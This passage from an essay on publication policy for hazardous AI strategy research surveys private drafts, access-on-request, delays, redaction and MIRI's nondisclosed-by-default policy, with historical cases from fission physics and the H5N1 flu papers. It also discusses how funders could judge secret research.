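A commenter on the critical post saw some value in an estimate like Cotra's if people make it privately and fully understand its limits, but thought it was a mistake to publish a number with so many caveats. In 2015 the commenter had to estimate the market for carbon-fibre car parts ten years ahead. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so the resulting report explained this and offered a flowchart of possible developments instead of a number.

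Circulating the draft only to chosen readers would have avoided the confusion Cotra was worried about. But it would also have prevented the best result of releasing it, which was that critics could measure its error once she had committed to a figure. Another commenter blamed the institution, arguing that any bureaucracy that commissions a long report can end up assigning it to someone who will sincerely reach a conclusion the bureaucracy doesn't find shocking. There is no direct evidence that this happened with Cotra, but if it did, readers chosen from the same institution would have been unlikely to notice.

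### Rethink Priorities' survey: access on request

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, tried something between an invitation and an open link for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), which Open Philanthropy had commissioned. In October and November 2022, the researchers sent questions to 229 people whom they had reason to think knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term stakes, and 107 (47%) replied. They asked each person for a "theory of victory", meaning the main high-level plan by which humanity could get through the development of transformative AI with lasting good results. They also asked how people would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, what other goals they would suggest, how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when transformative AI would arrive.

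An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a particular project. The researchers' example from global health is developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. The results recorded which goals a large part of a small field wanted to fund, which made them clearly strategy research and more sensitive than Cotra's forecast. Someone who opposed those goals could have used the results to decide what to block first.

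The public announcement, in March 2023, described the questions but not the findings. Readers who wanted a summary had to request access to an online folder and follow a policy on sharing the findings. Rethink Priorities expected to approve every request, and told anyone still waiting after two days to ask again, since the delay was probably a mistake. Two days after the announcement, someone asked why the summary wasn't in the post. Another reader answered that the report explained this in a section that people could read only after requesting access.

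One of the researchers later said that the team had approved every request, generally within a day, so the procedure kept out only people who didn't ask. It would not have stopped a determined opponent, but it did give Rethink Priorities a list of readers who had each requested access under stated terms, which is more control than Cotra had. The procedure also kept the findings away from anyone just looking for a striking number to quote.

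Restricting the results might also have made the respondents more candid. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one person recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in another survey of strategy researchers. They had also noticed their estimates drifting downwards when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting.

The response rates, however, don't show that restriction encourages people to take part. The organiser of that earlier survey approached about 117 people, of whom 44 (38%) replied, and published the anonymised answers. For *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts about safety practices for AGI companies. They received 51 responses (55%) and published the complete results. Rethink Priorities' response rate of 47% falls between the two. The comparison is weak because the groups and questions differed, and a response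 rate can't show whether people were honest.

In July 2023, four months after MichaelA and MaxRa had announced the survey, MichaelA reported that anyone with the link could now open the folder. The sharing policy still applied. MichaelA's view of the risks and benefits had changed, and the folder had apparently also reached the maximum number of people with whom one can share it individually. The survey had thus ended up on much the same terms as Cotra's draft, an open link with a request attached. (Rethink Priorities' own website went on telling readers to ask for access.)

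By then the findings were becoming dated, because the researchers had asked their questions before the release of ChatGPT, which opened up new possibilities in AI policy. One of the researchers warned that the report might now seem to have odd omissions. Four months is a long time to restrict access to such a document. Still, the report reached more than insiders. Two training programmes for people entering AI governance put it on their reading lists, and Luke Muehlhauser's public list of ideas for US AI policy linked to it a month after the announcement.

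Requiring readers to request access protects research more when the author is willing to refuse some of them. Abi Olvera and Rethink Priorities compiled a database of policy ideas for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and people working on such policy could apply for access through a form. Approval was not guaranteed, and everyone else could use a related public database. An author who screens readers has to spend time judging strangers, and will sometimes turn away a useful critic who is unknown in the field.

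The invented memo might need all of these arrangements. The list of officials should go by invitation to the few people who would do the briefing, since one leak would spoil it. The model behind the estimate could go to anyone who asks and has a plausible reason, because it needs critics the author doesn't already know. An open link with a polite request would be a poor choice for the estimate itself, because "nine months" is easy to repeat.

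## Publishing later or with parts left out

Private drafts limit who reads a document. An author can instead publish it to everyone, either after a delay or without the parts most likely to do harm. Neither option requires vetting readers. Physicists and biologists have tried both more often than strategy researchers have, so most of the evidence comes from them.

### When waiting helps

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other groups, describes several kinds of delay in its guidance on publishing machine learning research. Authors can hold a paper until they are satisfied with the protections against misuse. They can announce a release date in advance, which commits them to openness but gives people time to prepare. They can also wait for an event, such as news that another group is about to publish something similar.

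Waiting for protections makes sense if someone can use the time to build them. In computer security, a person who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes it, and publishes once the company has had time to fix it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reasoned similarly about dangerous flu research. Its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) says it may be appropriate to delay publishing a finding until countermeasures are widely available.

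Strategy authors often have nobody to warn who could fix the problem before publication. Partnership on AI notes the same difficulty with realistic fake video, which exploits human eyesight rather than a flaw that some company could repair. Similarly, if a paper claims that a short lead in AI is decisive, the remedy might be a treaty or better security at every leading laboratory, and nobody could arrange either during a six-month embargo. But a loophole in export controls is more like a software flaw, because one agency could close it before the paper came out.

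Delay also helps when the hazard fades on its own. Most of the danger in the invented memo's list of officials passes once the briefings are over, so the author could release the list then and let critics judge the approach.

Waiting to publish may change very little. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley point out in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that other laboratories may be making similar progress and may choose to publish it. One group's decision to wait might then delay a result by only a few months or years, so they suggest thinking about what defenders could do with that time. Partnership on AI adds that a competitor may use the delay to launch its own system with no protections. The equivalent in strategy research is withholding a careful forecast while a careless one gets all the attention.

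### What six months costs a forecast

Strategy research also goes out of date quickly. Suppose a researcher finishes a forecast about the next 24 months and holds it for six. A quarter of the period is over before anyone reads about it, and the loss is larger for readers who need time to act. If the forecast covers *H* months, a reader needs *L* months to act on it, and the author waits *d* months, then the time left in which acting could still matter is

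*H* − *L* − *d*

The delay uses up *d*/(*H* − *L*) of the useful time. A ministry that needs a year to get money approved has six useful months instead of 12, so it loses half. If it needs 18 months, it would have had six useful months and loses them all.

The forecast's numbers change too. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that an event will happen within the two years, with the same risk each month until it does. The chance that it happens during the six-month embargo is then 12%. If it doesn't, the chance for the remaining 18 months is about 32%, so the author has to recalculate or publish a figure that is already wrong.

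An author who accepts these losses to make a forecast less hazardous often makes it less useful at the same rate. A warning that a rival may pull ahead within two years can help a diplomat but also tempt a general to act, and both would use it in the same months. A delay that halves both the benefit and the harm leaves the balance between them unchanged. Waiting improves the balance only when the danger passes sooner than the usefulness, as it does with the list of officials.

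### The fission papers

In 1939, soon after learning that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, physicists had to decide whether to delay publication. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results among themselves. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard raised this with him.

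In early February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that he might send a cable about secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention the subject. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's group published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and he asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

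At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose combining delayed release with private circulation. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure that no harm would follow. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

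The plan came close to succeeding. Leading British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate although he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts. But Joliot refused. His group believed in open science and thought that a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they could tell, came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If someone broke the pact, the French would lose credit for their discoveries and perhaps lose their funding. And they didn't expect manuscripts circulating in four countries to stay out of Germany.

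Szilard had wanted Columbia to keep quiet even if the French published. He argued that Joliot would eventually have to give in, because Columbia could read Joliot's results while Joliot couldn't read Columbia's. His colleagues were not convinced, and they released their papers after Joliot refused. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The estimate was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments.

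After war broke out, Szilard tried again, starting with his own work. In February 1940 he sent *Physical Review* a paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon and asked the editor, John Tate, not to print it yet. Tate's receipt (1940) is dated 14 February. Carbon was important because a reactor of this kind needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption and found it was very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the figure, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him to. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, now called plutonium.

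This informal system missed at least one important paper. In June, *Physical Review* published an account by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of the first step towards plutonium. The two hadn't noticed its connection to fission. Other physicists protested, including some in Britain. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was writing to journal editors, proposing that they send him sensitive papers before publication. He passed the papers to a small committee of physicists, who decided which ones to hold. The government took no part. Breit expected to publish the held papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit.

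Most of the authors got their credit, but it took years. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) draws on Tate's correspondence from the spring of 1946, when he had 18 withheld articles and letters ready to print. Two of them, submitted in January and March 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium and appeared in April 1946. Five years later, two of their authors, Glenn Seaborg and McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Partnership on AI suggests a modern equivalent of the dated receipt. The author publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper, which lets anyone check later that the paper existed in that form.

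Tate's letters also show that the physicists had agreed to wait until publication was safe without settling who would decide that. Tate thought the papers contained nothing beyond what the government's own account of the bomb project had indicated the previous August. He still consulted the president of the American Physical Society, who worried about "spy scare hysteria" and sent him to a former head of declassification. The former head told Tate that he had no legal duty to ask anyone but that it would be prudent to ask somebody else.

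### What the physicists' secrecy achieved

That government account, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, describes Breit's committee as very successful in preventing publication. It also explains Joliot's refusal more simply, by saying that someone had sent a letter to *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact. Weart's version, which draws on the participants' papers and on interviews, is more convincing. Joliot did complain about a leak in his cable, but he meant a news story about an experiment in Washington, which Szilard considered harmless. The disagreement matters because better organisation could have prevented a stray publication but might not have won over people who doubted the whole idea.

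Whether the secrecy affected the war is harder to judge. Later in 1940, German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. That possibility is the best argument for the secrecy, but it depends on the Germans trusting an American number over their own and then building a bomb in time. Soviet, French and British scientists also neglected carbon, so the secrecy may have slowed allies too.

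The physicists managed to protect mostly data. The idea of a chain reaction had been in print since the spring of 1939, and the French estimate had already alerted governments to it. Strategy researchers should probably not expect to protect ideas any better, especially since outsiders could see that the physicists had gone quiet. TIME reported that American scientific publications were under voluntary censorship and that *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one, which was enough for any subscriber to tell that American physicists were hiding something.

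### Embargoes at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), two people with knowledge of the matter said that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

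All these accounts are based on one article, so they count as one source. DeepMind seems to have defended the new rules without denying them. According to the summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, a secondary source, it said that the changes help researchers learn early which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The embargo is therefore probably real, but we can't tell from these reports how many papers it has delayed.

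The six-month delay was reportedly meant to stop competitors from benefiting. That is a sensible length for the purpose, because a company can profit from a short head start even if everyone learns the same thing later. The same reasoning does not apply to hazardous research, since a malicious reader can still do the harm after six months. The tighter rules may also have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to do research, according to researchers at Zeki, which tracks where AI specialists work (Fortune, 2026). They point to a rise in departures at around the same time, which is suggestive but could have other causes.

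### Whether readers can fill the gap

Redaction lets an author publish most of a document immediately, but it protects the withheld part only if readers can't rebuild it from the rest. Convergence Analysis recommends checking whether they could. In a hypothetical case from Partnership on AI, an organisation publishes the parts of an AI system that it considers harmless, and a student uses them to reverse engineer the system and makes the result public.

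Readers often can't easily reconstruct what has been left out of a protocol or dataset. If a biologist deletes a list of mutations, readers can't tell from the paper's conclusion which mutations they were, and might need a laboratory and months of work to find out. The parts of an argument are more closely connected. These connections make it persuasive, but they also help a reader work out what is missing.

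Suppose the memo's estimate of nine months comes from two assumptions, invented for this example. A lead becomes decisive when the leader is three doublings ahead in some measure of ability, and each doubling takes three months. If the author deletes only "nine months", readers can recover it by multiplying three by three. They can also recover a deleted doubling time by dividing nine by three. To hide any one number, the author has to remove two, and then nobody can check the estimate.

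Readers can also infer what has been left out of an argument made in words. If a report urges governments to protect data centres from sabotage but omits its chapter on threats, most readers could guess what the chapter was about, and a competent saboteur could probably work out some of what it said.

Convergence Analysis gives an example that avoids this problem. Someone has a new argument that certain technologies could be very powerful and dangerous. They publish the part about catastrophic accidents but leave out the part about deliberate misuse, because the accident risk is enough to support their recommendations and writing about misuse might encourage it. This works because the two risks are separate reasons for the same conclusion, so omitting one doesn't weaken the other.

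The redaction offers only modest protection, though, because a reader who learns that a technology could kill millions of people by accident can easily wonder whether someone could do it on purpose. It is better at limiting an attention hazard, since the published text names no methods of misuse. The redaction works only while both risks call for the same response. Better safety training might prevent accidents but not theft, and an author who wants protection against theft will have trouble explaining why without mentioning misuse. Critics may also reject the accident argument, and the recommendations with it, without seeing the stronger reason for them.

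### The bird flu papers

Biologists tested redaction in 2011, after two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led a team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one in Japan and the United States. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. The teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* when the US government asked NSABB to review them.

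Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the board spent five and a half weeks on the papers, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November it recommended, for the first time, publishing the conclusions without the methods and data that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board wanted the general idea made public because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, and governments could now prepare for it.

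But some of the people preparing needed the details. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could look for the same mutations in wild viruses, and knowing them might help others develop vaccines. The journals agreed to consider redaction only if there was a way to give these people the full results, and the US government started looking for one.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the problem. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security. In their report, reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013), they asked who should qualify for access, which organisation should decide, and whether the details would stay confidential once laboratories around the world had them. They saw no way to set up a system for controlling access quickly. Some participants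 also thought that redaction would fail the rebuilding test, because the teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing information. The group concluded that redaction was not viable for these papers, given how urgently public health laboratories needed the results.

NSABB changed its advice at the end of March, after the teams had revised their papers. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further revision. The US government accepted the advice in April, as Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*.

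The majority had reasons for the reversal besides the problems with redaction, so the reversal doesn't prove that redaction doesn't work. The revised papers no longer seemed to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence suggested that the mutations would be useful for monitoring, and the board worried that other countries would resent the United States for withholding health information. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus appeared to be both lethal and airborne, and that his paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted that monitoring laboratories could make much use of the mutations soon. The board disagreed about how dangerous the paper was, and a better way to share it would not have settled that.

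Both sides still wanted a secure way to give sensitive research to people with a legitimate need for it. In November 2012, NSABB reported that none existed, which left authors to choose between open publication and severe restrictions such as classification. Sharing research this way may be easier for a strategy author. The memo's full text might be useful to 20 people whom the author can name, whereas the flu data was useful to laboratories in many countries. But the flu researchers had the advantage of being able to separate their most dangerous details from their conclusions.

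### Saying what is missing

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, sets rules for redacting some AI safety documents. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish reports on those models, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A large developer that fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

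Developers may remove material from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the removal. They must also keep the removed material for five years. Martinez (2025) points out that the permission to redact covers only published documents, and is concerned about developers that have signed confidentiality agreements with other companies.

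The duty to describe a redaction is useful because an unmarked one can mislead people. A critic who doesn't know that a premise is missing may attack the author for a gap that isn't in the original, or approve an argument the author never meant to stand alone. Keeping the original also makes it possible to check later whether the developer had a good reason, since readers can't tell from the redacted text whether the motive was caution or self-interest.

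The law doesn't cover think tanks, but the memo's author could follow the same rules voluntarily. The author could explain in a note that the public version omits a list of people to brief because opponents could reach them first, and a colleague could keep the complete copy. This would not work for the estimate of how long a decisive lead is, because explaining that the author removed it for being alarmingly short would reveal most of what the author wanted to hide.

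## Withholding by default: MIRI's policy from 2018

Authors who delay or redact a document still expect to publish it, and need a reason to hold anything back. In November 2018 MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, adopted the opposite default for its own work. Its executive director announced that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually in expectation of a specific safety benefit (Soares, 2018). He called such research "nondisclosed-by-default". According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first research organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings.

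The policy covered technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. MIRI's main project, which began in 2017, looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through many small corrections. Its researchers hoped to build AI on new foundations that people could understand from the start. Soares kept the technical details private but explained at length why MIRI was doing the work and why it had stopped sharing most of it. Because MIRI still published much of its strategy, its experience is only indirect evidence about withholding strategy research.

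### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Soares said he was describing his own thinking about the decision, and did not claim that it would persuade every rational person in his position. He was in a hurry because he thought AGI would probably cause a catastrophe if someone built it before researchers understood alignment. Writing papers and defending hunches to a wide audience took time that MIRI's researchers could spend on new work.

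Soares also doubted that outsiders would miss much. MIRI was aiming for what it called deconfusion, which meant being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Early work of this kind may be of little use to anyone else. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, and Soares thought most scientists could reasonably wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. MIRI had published logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, but machine learning researchers didn't use it. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood their purpose.

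The reason closest to an information hazard was that a better understanding of alignment might help people build more capable AI. Soares compared harmless insights to interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It keeps track of errors but doesn't speed anything up, so whoever discovers it can safely tell everyone. He compared riskier insights to probability theory, which can't sort photographs of cats on its own but was central to how researchers arrived at the neural networks that can. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble, and that this called for caution and perhaps very long delays. The worry matters less if AGI is close, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how companies build it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and Soares didn't want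 a policy that was safe only if it was near.

Soares and others at MIRI noticed that this worry also made them flinch away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to consider. MIRI tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating approval process. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and take their brainstorming further. A reader familiar with biosecurity recognised the problem, since people in that field also have to separate what they think about from what they discuss.

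Withholding by default helps partly because a team can check ideas later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team has 50 ideas, needs a day to judge whether each one could help AI capabilities, and ends up wanting to share five of them with outsiders. Checking every idea before anyone discusses it would take 50 days, while checking only the ones it releases would take five. Soares pointed out that MIRI benefited from this even when the fears about an idea turned out to be silly. But his evidence is that researchers felt freer, which doesn't show that they had better ideas.

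MIRI intended to share at least some of its findings eventually, because they could only help if they reached the people building AI. Withholding them let MIRI decide later which ones to develop further and whom to tell. It could tell the general public, other closed safety groups, or only groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. Soares acknowledged that waiting gives other researchers less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to waste effort discovering it themselves.

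Soares listed other drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback from people elsewhere and raise money. It would also do less to speed up other people's work, and keeping secrets would bring social and practical burdens. MIRI would try to make up for the loss in recruitment, and Soares wasn't very worried about helping others less, but he expected MIRI to suffer most of the remaining drawbacks in full. He called the damage to collaboration with outsiders working on the same problems a real drawback.

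Some of those outsiders commented on LessWrong under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). A student planning a dissertation on related problems thought it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, but understood the reasons for the policy. Another reader pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years prepare by reading its work, and suggested posting rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. A third thought withholding by default was very bad for building the field but made sense for a group focused on its own research.

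A later comment, apparently from inside MIRI, described a less demanding policy than the announcement suggests. Under this policy, a project should be made public without any bureaucracy if everyone involved thinks it obviously should be. The commenter thought the policy would mainly help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing, by removing the pressure to decide too early. The same comment warned that people who are used to publishing everything conclude too easily that their work is safe, but the policy leaves that judgement to the people who did the work. Even a harmless result stays private unless someone takes the trouble to release it. One observer knew of something that MIRI had decided not to publish in 2010 and suspected that people there had since forgotten about it.

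Conjecture, an alignment startup in London, adopted a more formal policy in 2022. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* had three tiers: staff could share secret projects only with selected individuals, private projects only with selected groups, and public projects with anyone, using discretion. The policy covered only information that could speed up AGI, and new technical projects that could conceivably do so were supposed to start as secret. Making a private project public required the agreement of everyone on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. MIRI applied one default to most of its research, whereas Conjecture labeled each project and kept a list of who knew about the restricted ones. Conjecture limited access because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰,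 or about 21%. But the chief executive had access to every project, while other employees might not know that some existed. Outside critics objected that staff might be unable to tell whether the company was adding to AI risk.

### Which reasons apply to strategy

Strategy researchers could benefit from working in private at least as much as MIRI did. The invented memo's author didn't know at the start whether a decisive lead in AI would be nine months or ten years. Someone who had to publish the answer might avoid the question, or stop work when the number began to look alarming. A private first stage is enough to remove that pressure. It also lets the author decide later who should read the result, and publishing it is still an option.

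MIRI's worry about advancing AI capabilities mostly doesn't apply to strategy research, because a paper about treaties won't teach anyone to build a better AI. A forecast that identifies the missing ingredient for AGI might be an exception. Strategy research has its own hazards, but authors can often see them sooner, so they have less need of a blanket rule. MIRI was worried about ideas that might follow from an insight five or ten years later, whereas the memo's author can already picture the official who would use "nine months" to argue for a race.

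Soares's argument that outsiders have little use for early ideas is also weaker for strategy research. Few people can follow logical induction, but many can follow an argument about an arms race, and some of them know things about governments that the author doesn't. Strategy researchers also can't easily set persuasion aside, because a strategy paper is useful only if it eventually changes what someone does. Soares could set it aside because he thought others concerned about AGI were already doing plenty of outreach, and because alignment research might succeed without a wide audience until quite late.

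Losing feedback is also likely to hurt strategy research more than it hurt MIRI. MIRI's researchers were writing software to test their intuitions, so they could discover that an idea was bad by running it, and strategy researchers seldom have such a test.

MIRI's rule normally requires a specific benefit from release, but the main benefit of publishing strategy research is often that a stranger might notice a mistake, and the author can't say in advance what that mistake would be. A think tank that applied the rule strictly would therefore tend to withhold the work that most needed criticism, even when nobody thought it was dangerous.

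### Paying for research that donors can't read

A month after MIRI's announcement, a writer who reviewed AI safety organisations every year for donors described the problem it created for them. An organisation that says its work is important but has to be secret may be telling the truth. It may also have failed to produce anything publishable, enjoy believing that it has exciting secrets, or be hiding something bad. Donors who fund it anyway risk rewarding charlatans, but refusing gives honest researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas for money.

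The difficulty is easy to state in terms of probability. After a year in which an organisation publishes nothing, a donor should update as follows:

odds that the work is valuable = earlier odds × P(silence | valuable) / P(silence | worthless)

If a group would stay silent whether it had valuable secrets or nothing to show, a donor can't tell from a year of silence which is the case.

One remedy the reviewer considered was to have the research done by people whose moral code donors understood and trusted completely, but the reviewer didn't think that MIRI, or many other organisations, met that standard. A more practical idea was for major donors to read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small donor thinks a secret project has a 50% chance of being valuable, and that a major donor would approve 80% of valuable projects and 30% of worthless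 ones. Approval then raises the small donor's estimate to about 73%. But if the major donor is close enough to the researchers to approve 80% of worthless projects too, the small donor learns nothing from the approval. The reviewer added that if MIRI already had major donors vouching for its work in this way, it was keeping the arrangement secret.

The reviewer repeated the objection in 2019, adding that talented but reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work. One reader was less concerned, and argued that outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's research even when it was open. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had engaged with it, but mostly to say that they didn't see why it would work. MIRI had once prepared a set of formal papers for a conference, and almost nobody read them or built on them. The reader still thought secrecy was bad for public discussion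 and recruitment.

Someone replied that at least one important outsider had checked MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Cotra, had the work evaluated and then made a large grant because of logical induction. The reader agreed, and for this reason wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the next few years. That seems a sensible compromise, since a donor can learn something about a team's ability from one good paper even if the rest of its work stays private.

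A researcher whom MIRI funded argued that donors can judge an organisation by its public output, whether or not it also does secret work. Donors already accept that some of a charity's money goes on administration, which doesn't directly produce anything they value. The argument holds if the public work is worth the whole donation. It is less helpful to a donor deciding whether to support MIRI for its main project, because the public papers revealed very little about that project.

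### What the funders saw

Before the policy, Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI depended heavily on published work. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. In 2017 it increased this to $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its technical advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research might be extremely valuable.

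Open Philanthropy continued to fund MIRI after the policy began. In April 2019 MIRI (2019) announced a two-year grant of $2,112,500 from the foundation. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gives the total as $2,652,500 after an addition that November. In 2020 the foundation recommended a further $7,703,750. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date and expected the foundation's money to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021.

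A committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers decided the size of both grants. If its members had read the secret research, they could have been the informed donors that the reviewer hoped for. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019), they reviewed "materials submitted by the organizations", met to discuss them and voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees. The foundation then averaged the votes. MIRI may have shown the committee some undisclosed research, or members may have learned about it in conversation, but nothing the foundation published about the grants confirms either.

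Open Philanthropy said that it had found it particularly hard to understand these grantees well enough to provide the oversight it wanted, and that it thought individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them. A small donor who treated the 2020 grant as an endorsement of MIRI's secret project would have made that mistake.

For both grants, the foundation wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups. This suggests the case for funding secret research in 2020 still depended partly on a favourable review of work MIRI had published before the policy.

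A smaller funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, was more explicit about relying on public evidence. In its *April 2020* (2020), the manager responsible for a $100,000 grant to MIRI said the organisation was hard to evaluate, partly because it kept much of its research private. The manager relied instead on the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires and a top philosophy journal's acceptance of a MIRI paper on decision theory. In the same round, another manager recommended $68,200 for Rethink Priorities, partly because its work was public. That manager expected people to be able to tell fairly clearly whether the research was good, and to learn sooner if they should stop funding it.

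MIRI went on raising large sums, even if secrecy made this harder, as Soares had expected. But it had spent years building a reputation with public work, such as its paper on logical induction, before it began withholding research by default in 2018. A new think tank that kept all its strategy papers private would have no such work to show.

### What happened to the research

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's decision was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. Some of that data came in December 2020, when MIRI (2020) published Soares's judgement that the project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was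 flawed. Others at MIRI still hoped to rescue parts of it.

In the 2019 discussion, the reader who trusted MIRI had imagined planning around its work for about five years, then learning that its researchers had long thought the work was doomed. The actual news came less abruptly, because MIRI's annual updates reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results at the end of 2019 and admitted failure a year later. These updates are some evidence against the suspicion that MIRI was using secrecy to hide idleness. But they didn't help outsiders learn from the failure, because outsiders still couldn't see what MIRI had tried.

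Most of MIRI's smaller programmes were also nondisclosed by default, but it continued to publish some research during these years. In 2020 it released work on Cartesian frames, a new way of describing an agent and its surroundings, and on infra-Bayesianism, which concerns reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis considered. MIRI cautioned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

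At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and politicians and the public had been more receptive to its warnings than it expected. It still did some technical research, but its new plans depended on reaching those audiences. MIRI's staff now publish strategy research openly, including Barnett and Scher's agenda, which proposes an "Off Switch", and in 2025 two of them wrote a bestselling book about the dangers of superintelligence.

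MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years at the end of 2025, and a potential donor asked for a concrete list of its outputs and budgets. The donor thought MIRI had withheld most of its work as hazardous, and suggested that it could at least describe the safer projects and say how many hours had gone into the dangerous ones. An employee, giving a personal opinion, replied that this overstated the role of secrecy. MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years earlier for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. But the employee said it avoided publishing complete lists so that it could try many unusual things without justifying each one, and that donors who wanted a more specific product should give elsewhere.

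The potential donor then asked which projects had succeeded and which failures had been reasonable bets. The employee thought MIRI's published work on the foundations of agency had been a clear success. The employee said a large, speculative research effort in 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. This was probably the effort that Soares had given up on. The employee thought MIRI was good at estimating its projects' chances of success, but outsiders can't check that without a list of the estimates.

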